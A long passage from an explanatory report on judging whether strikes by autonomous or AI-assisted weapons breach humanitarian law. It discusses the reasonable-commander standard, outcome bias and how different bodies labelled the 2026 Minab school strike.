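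Sloane also examines an attempt by the philosophers Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit to make the standard more definite. They proposed that commanders should accept only as much harm to enemy civilians as they would if those civilians were their own citizens. A tester could put that question to a panel of officers and record the answers. Sloane objects that the answers would vary too much between armies, since a government that cared little for its own people could justify almost any number of deaths.

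The US military used a *non-combatant casualty cutoff value*, a number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed approval from someone more senior. These values became common during the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, according to Defense Daily. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), from the Dutch research institute HCSS, cites them as an example of how armies turn complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds.

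The cutoff only determines who may approve a strike, so it doesn't work as a pass mark. If the cutoff is five, a strike expected to kill three civilians to destroy one parked army motorcycle is below it but very likely unlawful. A strike expected to kill eight may be lawful if it stops a rocket attack on a city, although a more senior officer has to approve it. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018; the legal rule on excessive harm stayed the same.

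Testers can still include cases at the extremes, such as Corn's example of an army kitchen in a school full of children. For cases in between, they can supply the expected harm and the stipulated advantage, but people have to decide the label.

### A record with separate fields

A single label such as "wrongful" does not show which parts of it came from the script and which from a judge. Testers can keep these parts distinct by recording six separate fields for each engagement. This invented record continues the example of the man at the roadside.

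| Field | Example entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts of the world | A civilian buries a bomb beside a road at 18:10. At 18:25 he is walking home, unarmed and alone. | Script |
| Information available | The camera showed him digging but did not show a bomb. The software rated him 85 per cent likely to be a lawful target. Expected harm to others: none. | Logs |
| Options open | Inspect the hole with a second camera: 40 seconds, no risk to troops, 5 per cent chance of losing him. | Script and logs |
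| Decision | Before launch, the operator set the required confidence at 80 per cent. The weapon fired at 18:25 without a further check. | Logs |
| Harm | The man dies. Nobody else is hurt. | Simulation |
| Legal verdict | Distinction: disputed, because the judges disagree about whether he was still taking part in hostilities. Precautions: breached, because the second camera was a feasible check. Proportionality: not breached. Overall: wrongful. | Judges |

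In a simulation, testers can fill in the first five fields without a lawyer if they keep legal conclusions out of them. The entry under "options open" should therefore give the 40 seconds and the 5 per cent, and leave the word "feasible" to the judges. These fields are much harder to fill in after a real strike, especially the one for what the attacker knew.

The judges should give a verdict on each rule and state the certainty threshold they applied. If the army later raises its threshold from 80 to 90 per cent, testers can find every shot fired at 85 per cent certainty and correct its label without rerunning the test. The record also shows where two judges disagree. Someone can check the footage if they disagree about what the camera showed, but more footage will not help them decide whether a man walking home is still taking part in hostilities.

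## How can testers judge what a commander would have known?

The record of an engagement has a field for the information available to the attacker. Logs can show what the weapon's camera recorded and what appeared on a screen. But the legal standard is a reasonable commander, who would also read the reports that reach headquarters and ask for another look when something seems odd. Before anyone can call an attack wrongful, testers have to decide how much of this extra knowledge to credit to the attacker, a problem courts have struggled with since 1948.

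### Where the standard comes from

In late 1944, Lothar Rendulic commanded a German army retreating from Finland into Norway. His troops removed most of the population of the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges, ports and communication lines so that the pursuing Soviet forces could not use them. The Soviets did not follow as far as he had expected. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried him for the destruction. The judges conceded that, in retrospect, there may have been no military need for it, but they felt "obliged to judge the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time" (judgment reprinted in United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949).

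Rendulic knew that the Soviets had excellent troops, two or three land routes and enough ships to land behind him. Extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The judges held that he could honestly have concluded from this that the destruction was urgently necessary, and they acquitted him on that charge. Lawyers now call the ban on judging commanders with hindsight the Rendulic rule.

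A mistaken decision must now be both honest and objectively reasonable, and an attacker who fails to check the available information is not being reasonable. The legal scholar Nobuo Hayashi explains this standard in the Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* (2023), which summarises a book he co-edited on the Rendulic case.

The book's historians also doubt that Rendulic's mistake was honest. He thought some destruction was necessary, but they think it unlikely that he devastated the whole region because of his own assessment of the danger. That plan came from Terboven, the head of the German occupation regime in Norway, and Hitler ordered it on 28 October 1944. The tribunal largely took Rendulic's word for how things had looked to him, and did not work out what he knew, or could reasonably have known, at each place and time. It may therefore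 have misjudged how the situation looked to him, even though this is the best-known case on judging a decision as it appeared at the time. Testers should prefer records made before the attack to later accounts of what people believed.

The term "reasonable military commander" appears in a June 2000 report to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A committee had examined NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, in which about 500 civilians died over 10,484 strike sorties, and found no incident that it thought the prosecutor should investigate. The committee thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative weight to military advantage and civilian injury. It also doubted that commanders from different military traditions would always agree in close cases. It left the weighing to the reasonable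 military commander, and so chose one profession's values as the standard, but it expected such commanders to agree in many cases where the harm was clearly disproportionate.

Three years later, the same tribunal's judges convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. To judge proportionality, they asked whether "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Such a person may know more than the actual attacker did, and would not misread a clear report. Nasu explains in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025) that, for distinction, the judges required proof that a reasonable person could not have believed the victims were combatants.

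### Known, should have known, could have found out

Under each of these standards, the commander is judged on more than what he or she actually knew. Testers can sort the information into three groups.

The commander actually *knew* the information that reached him and that he took in, and he *should have known* any other information that had already arrived and that a competent officer would have read. The Nuremberg judges who acquitted Rendulic of devastation would not let generals deny knowledge of reports sent to their own headquarters. They were discussing generals who governed occupied territory, but their reasoning applies easily to decisions to attack.

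The remaining group is what the commander *could feasibly have found out*, meaning information that nobody on the attacking side had yet but that a practicable check would have produced. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, the same judges held that a general who receives an inadequate report must demand a fuller one. The ICTY committee likewise expected commanders to set up an effective system for gathering intelligence on targets, and to have their forces use available technical means to identify them. It called this duty "high but not absolute". Facts that no practicable check would have revealed are hindsight, and testers should keep them out of the record the judges see.

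A strike near Kunduz in northern Afghanistan shows why the groups need separate answers. One night in early September 2009, two fuel trucks that the Taliban had stolen from NATO forces got stuck on a river bank, and scores of local people came to siphon off the fuel. *How do you judge tough military decisions?* (Furze, 2019) reports that an American jet then bombed the trucks at the request of German forces, killing up to 142 people, most of them civilians. Germany's federal prosecutor cleared the two German officers who had called in the strike, finding that neither knew civilians were there.

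That finding is about what the officers knew. A tester would also have to ask whether they should have realised that people gathering around a stranded fuel truck might be villagers, and whether another check would have shown if they were. The officers' lack of knowledge doesn't answer either question, though the answers might also favour them.

### Applying the law before and after an attack

Nasu, a law professor at West Point, argues that soldiers and reviewers have begun to apply the same law in different ways. In *operational application*, which concerns future attacks, armies build the rules into training, orders and supervision so that reasonable decision-makers follow them almost by reflex. In *adjudicative application*, a court or commission decides after an attack whether to punish someone or compensate victims.

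Nasu thinks the two diverge mainly because reviewers cannot see what the commander saw. Armies keep their intelligence secret, and the attack itself often destroys the evidence that a building had a military use. Reviewers then tend to infer a breach from the damage. His examples include the United Nations inquiry into Israel's 2009 operation in Gaza, which treated strikes on government buildings as deliberate attacks on civilian objects because it had found no indication of military use.

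Fixed numerical rules can go wrong in a similar way. The judges who tried Ante Gotovina over the shelling of Knin presumed that any shell landing more than 200 metres from an identified military target was unlawful. The appeal judges rejected this, partly because the gunners might have been firing at trucks or tanks that had since moved.

A soldier who doubts whether a man is a fighter must presume he is a civilian, but if a court is unsure after the attack, the soldier gets the benefit of the doubt. In a simulation, the script specifies who the man was, but judges may still be unsure whether the attacker's belief about him was reasonable. The test's rules need to specify whether to label such cases "not wrongful" or "disputed".

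Nasu says reviewers should defer to professional military judgement where they lack the expertise or information to reach an objective finding, and should not make the army prove its innocence. To find a breach, they would then need evidence that the target could not have been a military objective, or that the civilian casualties could not have been justified. They should infer an intent to attack civilians only if nothing indicated a possible military use, and should look for repeated errors that nobody corrected. They should also allow for circumstances beyond the commander's control and for differences in technology and resources, and should not rule on decisions that are reasonably contestable.

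His best example of a repeated error comes from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Two of four Eritrean sorties against the airfield at Mekele dropped cluster munitions on a civilian neighbourhood instead. The commission that later heard the two countries' claims could not establish why, though bad target data and a programming error were both possible. It found "a lack of essential care" because the failure had recurred and Eritrea had not acted to prevent another, but it did not find that Eritrea had deliberately attacked civilians.

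Testers can look for such patterns much more thoroughly than a commission can, since they can fly the same sortie 100 times. The case for deference is also weaker in a test, because testers can have the logs and can put experienced officers among the judges, while Nasu's reviewers are outsiders without the files. Nasu accepts that technical errors in artificial intelligence and image recognition would fall outside adjudication, though he does not think that a duty disappears because outsiders cannot verify it. A test that adopted his limits unchanged would miss many of the errors its designers most want to find.

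### Rebuilding the decision

Suppose a commander in a simulated test activates an autonomous weapon at 05:10 to search a valley for a mobile rocket launcher that had fired from there 20 minutes earlier. At 05:42 the weapon finds a truck parked beside a farmhouse with a long load under a tarpaulin, and rates it 88 per cent likely to be the launcher. An operator watching the feed has ten seconds to call off the attack but lets it go ahead. The attack kills the driver of the truck, which was carrying irrigation pipes.

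Testers could turn the reasonable-commander standard into five steps:

1. Fix the moment of decision, and name the person who could decide at that moment.
2. Rebuild the information available by then, and leave out anything that arrived later.
3. Add what reasonable checks would have shown.
4. Hide the outcome from the judges.
5. Ask the judges whether a reasonable commander could have let the attack go ahead.

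It can be hard to fix the moment at which to judge a commander's knowledge, because one attack can contain several decisions. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft launched a laser-guided bomb at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. By NATO's account, which the ICTY committee reprinted, the person guiding the bomb saw a passenger train less than a second before impact, too late to divert the bomb. The aircraft then circled back and launched a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and the second bomb hit it too. At least ten people died. A single label for the whole attack would hide the fact that the crew had not seen a train when they launched the first bomb but knew they had hit one when they launched the second.

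The invented attack has two such moments. At 05:10 the commander had to consider what the weapon might encounter in the valley, including farm vehicles. At 05:42 the operator had to consider one particular truck. Testers should label the two decisions separately, because the operator may be careless even when the commander activated the weapon carefully, and ten seconds is too little time for a careful operator to make up for a careless activation.

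The Grdelica case also shows how the second step can go wrong. Ekkehard Wenz, a German technical analyst, questioned the speed of the cockpit video NATO had released and argued that the crew had considerably longer to react than it suggested. The committee reviewed his report alongside NATO's material, but according to the ICTY it worked only from documents and relied heavily on NATO's press statements. Testers can avoid such disputes by taking timestamped logs directly from the weapon and the operator's console.

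Adding the results of checks the weapon did not make can reintroduce hindsight. In the invented test, a lower pass would have taken 30 seconds and shown the open ends of the pipes. Judges who know this will probably find it obvious that the weapon should have made the pass. They should first see only the drawbacks of the pass and how likely it was to help, then decide whether a reasonable commander would have wanted it. If so, the failure to make the pass is a breach of precautions, and what the pass would have shown can enter the record. Otherwise, the judges should never see that result.

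Sometimes a judge has to look beyond the single attack. The ICTY committee noted that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they worked in a very high percentage of cases. The record should therefore also include whatever past results the army had by 05:42.

### Whose knowledge counts for a machine?

Rendulic's case concerned one commander at one headquarters, but with an autonomous weapon, the relevant information may be spread among people who never speak to each other, and some of it may never reach a person. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that it is still unclear how legal duties are divided between the commander and the many others involved, including developers. They urge states to clarify what knowledge and care the law requires of each.

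In the invented test, the information was spread like this:

| Where the information was | What it was |
|---|---|
| Sensor log | One frame showed the open ends of the pipes. The software discarded it as blurred. |
| Operator | A still image of the truck, the 88 per cent rating and ten seconds to react. |
| Commander | A launcher had fired from the valley, and families lived on the farms. An unread report at headquarters mentioned trucks bringing irrigation pipes to the valley that week. |
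| Developer | In trials, only 70 of every 100 trucks rated 88 per cent were launchers. Nobody had told the commander. |

If the software discarded a sensor frame and no human saw it, the frame fits best under what the army could feasibly have found out. Judges can then ask whether a reasonable design would have kept the frame and shown it to the operator in time. Counting everything in the sensor log as known would make the commander responsible for a frame that no human saw. Ignoring the log altogether would reward a developer whose software discards useful evidence.

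If testers counted only what the operator knew, they would reward an army for giving its operators worse screens, just as a legal label can favour a weapon with a blurred camera.

The traditional choice is to judge by the commander's knowledge. The Nuremberg judges did not accept unread reports as an excuse, so the report about the pipes would count against him. It is less clear whether the developer's trial results would. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 after a targeting error. Nasu recounts that the ICTY's prosecutor was advised that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. The same reasoning would protect a commander who never received the trial results.

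That advice was about punishing individuals, and a test has a different purpose. Bo and colleagues explain that a state can be responsible for a breach by any agent whose conduct the law attributes to it, although it can be hard to show how several people's failures are connected. For a test of the weapon together with the army's procedures, it makes more sense to pool the knowledge of everyone who had a duty to pass it on. Otherwise the operator, the commander and the developer could each have a good excuse, and the driver's death would be left out of the failure rate.

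Pooling what several people knew sets a stricter standard than a criminal court would apply to any one of them. A private developer's knowledge may not count as the state's. Testers who pool knowledge should say so and record who held each piece of information. Digital logs should help, though Bo and colleagues warn that the opacity of artificial intelligence can make it hard to reconstruct an incident.

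### Why the outcome has to stay hidden

*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Telling people to ignore the outcome does not reliably prevent this bias.

Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise in Investigations under International Humanitarian Law*, tested whether knowing the outcome changes how people judge decisions to attack. They wrote three hypothetical cases, one of them inspired by the Kunduz strike. All participants received the same facts about the decision, but some were told that civilians had died and others that none had. Under the ban on hindsight, the two versions of each case should have received the same verdict. The outcome influenced most participants to some degree, and they tended to call the attack unlawful if civilians had died and lawful if they had not.

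The researchers compared four groups: Israeli students with field combat experience, Israeli students without it, students in Melbourne, and officers of the Australian Defence Force. All four showed outcome bias. Furze reports that the Australian officers resisted it better than most, but the Israeli students with combat experience were least affected. Broude and Levy cautiously conclude that people with operational experience may be less prone to the bias than legal experts.

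This gives some support for including people with field experience among the judges of a test. Combat experience may not be the cause of the difference, though, because participants were not randomly assigned to combat and the groups may have differed in other ways. Levy also warns against simply handing the job to experienced officers, because overconfidence can be as strong a bias as this one. She mentions research suggesting that people act more cautiously when they expect others to judge them in hindsight. A developer who expects biased labels has a similar incentive to be cautious, and might design a weapon to hold fire even when it should fire to protect someone.

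Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2022), studied how hindsight bias works and how to reduce it. They ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. The first used a fictional strawberry farmer, Ms Russel, who houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She expects no flood this year and spends the money for flood protection on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unforeseen storm floods the houses, killing a worker and his two children.

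The researchers kept the answers of 169 American participants, each of whom read only one version. Those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely from the start and that Ms Russel had less reason to rule it out. They also rated her more negligent, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment.

The researchers' analysis of how these ratings were connected suggests that learning of a bad outcome changed people's view of what Ms Russel had reason to believe, which made her seem more negligent and therefore more to blame. Once the analysis accounted for this, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame. It still had a significant effect on punishment, because changed views of probability and negligence explained only about a third of that effect. A tester's label is closer to a finding of negligence than to a decision about punishment, so the distorted view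 of probability is the main thing to prevent.

Most people do not seem to believe, on reflection, that outcomes should matter, at least for judgments of negligence and blame. When participants could compare both versions of a story, the outcome affected their judgments much less.

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three remedies. In *probability anchoring*, participants estimated the risk before they learned what had happened. In *counterfactual priming*, they thought about other ways events could have turned out. Both helped somewhat, but neither removed the bias. *Probability stabilizing*, in which an expert stated how likely the harm had been before it happened, worked best.

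The participants were laypeople, and a story about a farm differs from a missile strike, but the results fit well with what testers can do. A court usually knows that somebody died, but testers can withhold the outcome from a panel, so blinding should be a standard rule. When blinding isn't possible, for example because the judges have heard about the incident, testers can run the attack 1,000 times and give the judges the probability of harm. The runs must reflect what the attacker could have known. In the invented case, the truck should be carrying pipes about as often as the evidence at 05:42 suggested. If testers simply replayed the script, it would be carrying pipes in every run.

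Hiding the outcome from judges removes the circumstantial evidence that Corn finds in results. Judges lose little in a simulation with complete logs, because the logs are better evidence of what the attacker intended. Reviewers of a real strike, however, may have almost no evidence except the results.

### Twenty officers, one record

The last step is to judge. Suppose the testers give 20 officers the same record of the truck in the valley. It contains the operator's image and the 88 per cent rating, what the commander knew, the unread report about the pipes, and how long the lower pass would have taken. It leaves out the developer's trial results, what the lower pass would have shown, and what happened in the end. Each officer imagines being in the operator's place at 05:42.

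Thirteen of the 20 would have held fire. Eight wanted the lower pass first, three thought 88 per cent was too uncertain for an attack so close to a family's house, and two thought destroying one launcher was not worth the danger to the farm. The other seven would have let the attack go ahead, mostly because the launcher had already fired once that morning and might soon kill soldiers.

All 20 had the same facts and none misread them, but they differed over how much risk to accept and for whose benefit. The ICTY committee expected this kind of disagreement in close cases. The legal standard refers to *the* reasonable commander as if there were only one, but real officers in a replay give a range of answers. In an easy case, such as an attack on a truck that everyone can see is full of children, their answers would hardly differ.

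Does 13 out of 20 make the attack wrongful? Not by itself, because the officers said what they would have done, and a person can hold fire while accepting that a colleague might reasonably have fired. The testers should ask about that too. Suppose only six of the 20 say that no reasonable commander could have let the attack go ahead. The label then depends on the rule the test has adopted:

| Rule for the label | Result | Label |
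|---|---|---|
| Wrongful if most officers would have held fire | 13 of 20 | Wrongful |
| Wrongful if most officers call the attack unreasonable | 6 of 20 | Not wrongful |
| Disputed unless at least 16 officers agree on whether it was unreasonable | 14 to 6 | Disputed |

The case law does not settle which rule is right. The Galić judges' test for distinction makes an attack wrongful only if a reasonable person *could not* have believed the target was lawful, so a few reasonable officers who would have fired might be enough to excuse it. For proportionality, the same judges asked whether a reasonable person *could* have expected excessive casualties. Read literally, that test would make an attack wrongful even if only a few reasonable officers expected such casualties. Nasu's advice to stay out of grey areas would also lead to a label of "not wrongful" when officers disagree.

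The choice of officers matters as well. With a sample of 20, the share of all the army's officers who would have held fire could plausibly be from about 43 to 82 per cent, so most of another 20 might say they would have fired. Twenty human rights lawyers might split differently. The Lieber Institute piece notes a dispute over whether the reasonable commander should be a military person or an ordinary person who can also imagine the attack from the victims' side.

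Testers should therefore record the 13 and the six next to the label, along with who the officers were and which question they answered. If ten of 1,000 engagements in a test resembled this one, switching from the first rule in the table to the second would lower the apparent failure rate by one percentage point.

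## Why was the Minab school strike labelled in different ways?

All 20 officers in the invented test read the same record, but people who judge a real attack rarely do. US officials call the US strike on a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab a mistake, UN investigators call it a war crime, and several lawyers choose a label in between. The weapon was not autonomous, because people chose the target and set the coordinates, but testers scoring an autonomous weapon would face the same questions.

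### What happened on 28 February 2026

On the morning of the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school during classes. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Most of the pupils were girls aged 7 to 12. The school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, and its building had once been part of the base. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, the base was a lawful target but the school was not.

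The US is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks, and by early March a preliminary military review had found that its forces were probably responsible. The US government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026) reports that in March President Trump suggested Iran might have carried out the strike, because "other nations have Tomahawks".

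Sources disagree on the death toll. The UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran counted at least 156 dead, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). In March, the mission's chair had put the toll at more than 168 (UN News, 2026). Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says more than 170 people died. Kumar of Human Rights Watch gives a figure of 175 or more in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (2026), and adds that Iran's internet shutdown makes independent research difficult. None of the legal verdicts depends on which figure is right.

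The number of missiles matters more. The UN mission found that two hit the school a short time apart, and that the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first. Just Security reports three. Testers have one decision to judge if all the missiles followed a preset plan, but at least two if someone could have called off the later ones after seeing the first one hit, as with the two bombs at the Grdelica bridge.

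Accounts also differ on why the US chose the building. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says the US relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Pentagon officials have mentioned only an outdated file.

### What the attackers could have known

That file came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which still listed the school as part of the base. Officers at Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the attack, used it to set the coordinates. Evidence against the listing had been building up for a decade:

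- **2016 to 2017:** Satellite images show a new wall between the school and the base. Kumar cites Human Rights Watch, which dates it to between February and September 2016. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* reports that the walls and separate entrances appear to have been complete by 2017.
- **2018:** An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.
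- **2019:** A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them, but in a system with no connection to the main database used for targeting.
- **Over several years:** The school ran a public website with photographs of girls in uniform.

No public evidence shows that the officers who approved the strike knew the building was a school. It is harder to say whether they should have known. The US military had held the analyst's note since 2019, but the note was not in the main database. It is therefore evidence that the attackers should have known if testers pool the knowledge of everyone who had a duty to pass the note on, but probably not if testers judge the approving officers alone.

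The wall, the markings and the website are easier to classify, because a feasible check would have revealed them. The school was a fixed building, visible in commercial satellite images, and nobody had to decide in ten seconds. Boothby, a retired senior lawyer from Britain's Royal Air Force, points out in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that the long military build-up before the war gave planners every opportunity to choose the first day's targets carefully.

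### What the Pentagon's inquiry reportedly found

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March. Most of what the public knows about its findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. They told the Los Angeles Times that the strike resulted from many small failures rather than one catastrophic decision.

One failure was haste. The administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before this attack they did much of that work in several minutes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 streams of data for commanders.

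The officials also blamed staff cuts. Secretary Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the error.

The officials said some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven's artificial intelligence, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing shows its software was at fault. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

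Palantir's answer and the officials' account can both be true. The wrong entry was in the database before Maven processed it, and the software may have worked as the contract required. But if officers believed that Maven was checking the data, and Palantir believed that the officers were checking it, then nobody was checking it. A test that scored only the software would miss this failure.

The Pentagon has not released its report, although officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the Pentagon 30 days to hand the report to a committee, starting only once the report is complete. On 22 November, after the elections,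 a Russian news site summarising an article in The Atlantic wrote that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed.

### Negligence, recklessness and intent

A *war crime* is a serious violation of humanitarian law that an individual commits with a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call the *mental element*. Most of the argument about Minab concerns that state of mind.

Suppose a commander approves a strike on a building that turns out to be a school. If he knew it was a school, he acted with *intent*. If he didn't realize that the file on the building might be out of date, but should have, he was *negligent*. If someone warned him that the file was ten years old and that the building might now be a school, and he approved the strike without checking, he was *reckless*. He did not want to hit a school, but he knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason.

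Intent is clearly enough for a war crime and negligence is not, but courts disagree about recklessness. Kumar traces one line of cases to the ICTY, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Its judges took the word "wilful", which Additional Protocol I uses for its gravest breaches, to include recklessness. In the Galić case they held that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully". The Italian jurist Antonio Cassese gave the example of a person who shells a town, taking a high and unjustifiable risk of killing civilians without wanting to kill them.

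In US military law, "willfully" generally means deliberately. The US has not ratified the Protocol, and it usually charges its soldiers under its own military code, which contains ordinary offences such as murder but no specific war crimes. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, poor military judgement, such as a mistake that kills civilians, does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions.

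But not all international courts take the ICTY's view. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, requires intent and knowledge, and Just Security concludes that an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of that. A reckless commander could therefore be convicted by one international court and acquitted by another. According to Just Security, the likelier charge is *dereliction of duty*, an offence under US military law. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular person had a duty to keep the data current, knew or should have known of that duty, and at least negligently failed to carry it out.

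### Where the verdicts part

US officials say nobody meant to hit a school. Boothby assumes that US forces carried out the attack and that the school had no military use. On those assumptions, the attack appears to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. He would call it a war crime only if someone with the necessary knowledge intentionally directed it at civilians or a civilian object.

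More than 100 international law experts based in the US wrote in a joint statement on 2 April 2026 that the strike "likely violates international humanitarian law" and could also be a war crime if evidence showed that those responsible were reckless. The signatories included Michael Schmitt, who co-wrote the formula for attacks on uncertain targets.

On 17 September, the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's. The New Republic's *U.N. Finds Trump Likely Committed War Crimes in Iran War* quotes the mission's central finding that the failure to update the database and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". In the mission's view, the US was aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acted recklessly.

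| | Did the attack break humanitarian law? | Can recklessness make it a war crime? | Does the evidence show recklessness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US officials | They call it a mistake and have published no legal finding | Generally not, under US military law | They have not said |
| Boothby | Apparently | Not for the crimes he discusses | Would not be enough |
| US-based experts | Likely | Yes | Not yet, as of April |
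| UN mission | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The officials disagree with everyone else in the table about what a mistake excuses. The officials address whether anyone wanted to hit a school. The others also consider what the attackers were required to check, so an honest mistake can still be a breach if it resulted from poor checking.

A further dispute affects the first column. According to Just Security, the rule of distinction is objective, so an attack on a school breaches it whatever the attacker believed. The US interprets the rule as having an exception for reasonable beliefs held in good faith. Under that interpretation, the officers might not have breached distinction if they had good reason to trust the database. Proportionality is no easier to judge, since officers who believed the building was an empty military facility would have expected little civilian harm. Both judgements then depend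 on whether the officers had checked properly, which is a question about precautions.

Boothby and the US-based experts agree that the attack probably broke the law. They disagree about whether recklessness can be enough for a war crime, and no new fact about Minab would settle that. The experts and the UN mission agree that it can be enough but differ on the evidence, because the mission thinks it has found the recklessness that the experts said someone would need to show. Since Boothby disagrees with the mission on the law, he could accept every fact in its report and still not call the attack a war crime.

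Iran's foreign ministry uses a fifth label, "deliberate and wanton destruction". This label applies only if someone knew that the building was a school, and nothing the Pentagon officials or the UN mission have reported shows that anyone in the targeting chain knew this.

The mission's finding of recklessness is the most contested step. The mission relied on 73 interviews, satellite images, videos and munitions analysis. This evidence can show what hit the school but not what an American officer was thinking. According to Savage Minds' *School Deaths and Narco Killings*, the mission inferred recklessness partly from the outdated database and partly from the low priority the administration gave to preventing civilian harm, including scornful public remarks about humanitarian law. The White House dismissed the mission's report. Lawyers have also criticised it. Rona (2026) writes in *Parsing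 the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

A hypothetical example shows why the inference is weak. Suppose one target file in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, and a commander strikes 1,000 targets in a day. The risk for each target is 0.1 per cent, but the chance of hitting at least one civilian building is about 63 per cent. A commander who knew these figures would be aware of a substantial risk across the day's strikes, but not for any particular building. The mission's finding concerns the school itself, so to support it, investigators would need to show that someone knew the school's file was old or had doubts about the building.

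Boothby's questions for the Pentagon's inquiry include whether planners had information that raised doubts and whether it reached the people who made the decision. If the answer to both is yes, the experts' condition for a war crime may be met. He also thinks Iran seems to have broken its own duty to protect civilians by locating a school so close to a base, though that is a separate judgement from the one about the strike.

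### One mistake or a faulty system?

Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor and former special counsel at the Defense Department, and Azmat Khan of Columbia University argue in "Mistakes in War" that such errors are often not isolated accidents. As Kumar summarises their work, many come from identifiable and predictable failures in the system, and they find evidence that international law would treat these failures as war crimes.

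Kumar's examples include the 2015 US attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, the Afghan city near which an American jet had bombed the fuel trucks six years earlier. US forces struck the hospital repeatedly. The military's investigation found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but it did not call the strikes war crimes because, it said, that label is "typically reserved for intentional acts". The personnel involved received only minor discipline. The US thus accepted that an attack could be both unintended and a breach, which the word "mistake" obscures when officials use it about Minab.

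Two bad strikes may have unrelated causes, so they do not prove that a system is at fault. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer parallel to Minab, because the US reportedly relied on an outdated map. An error is harder to excuse when it has happened before, as with the Eritrean sorties against Mekele.

The introduction to Boothby's article, on Duke University's Lawfire blog, takes the opposite view of the record and treats the number of civilian deaths as evidence of care, given that the US and Israel had struck more than 15,000 targets by late March. One strike like Minab in 15,000 would be a rate below 0.01 per cent. But that figure includes only errors that outsiders have discovered, and a mistaken strike on a warehouse is much easier to overlook than one on a school full of children. The targets were also listed in the same database and went through the same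 hurried review, so one outdated file is a reason to look for others.

Testers who record a similar failure should therefore label the last officer's decision and also the earlier decisions to leave the databases unconnected and to plan without the civilian harm team, because those earlier decisions affect every later strike.

### The label under each definition

The table treats the whole attack as one engagement and applies the six definitions of failure to the evidence public by late November 2026.

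| Definition of failure | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian killed | Failure | Every count puts the dead above 150. |
| Unintended target | Disputed | The attackers meant to hit this building but apparently not the children in it. The Pentagon's definition covers both persons and objects. |
| Target really civilian | Failure | The building was a working school, and the UN mission found no evidence of military use. |
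| Rules of engagement broken | Unknown | Public accounts do not give the rules in force that day. |
| Humanitarian law broken | Probably a failure | Feasible checks would have revealed the school, and planners had time to make them. |
| War crime | Disputed | Under the Rome Statute, someone must have known that the target was civilian. Under the ICTY's reading, awareness of a serious risk could be enough, but the public evidence of that awareness is indirect. |

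## How far do qualified judges agree?

The officials and lawyers who disagree about Minab have seen different evidence, and some apply different law. An experiment can remove both differences by giving everyone the same facts and the same question. A few researchers have done this for decisions about lethal force, and the experts still disagreed, most of all about proportionality.

### How many civilian deaths are too many?

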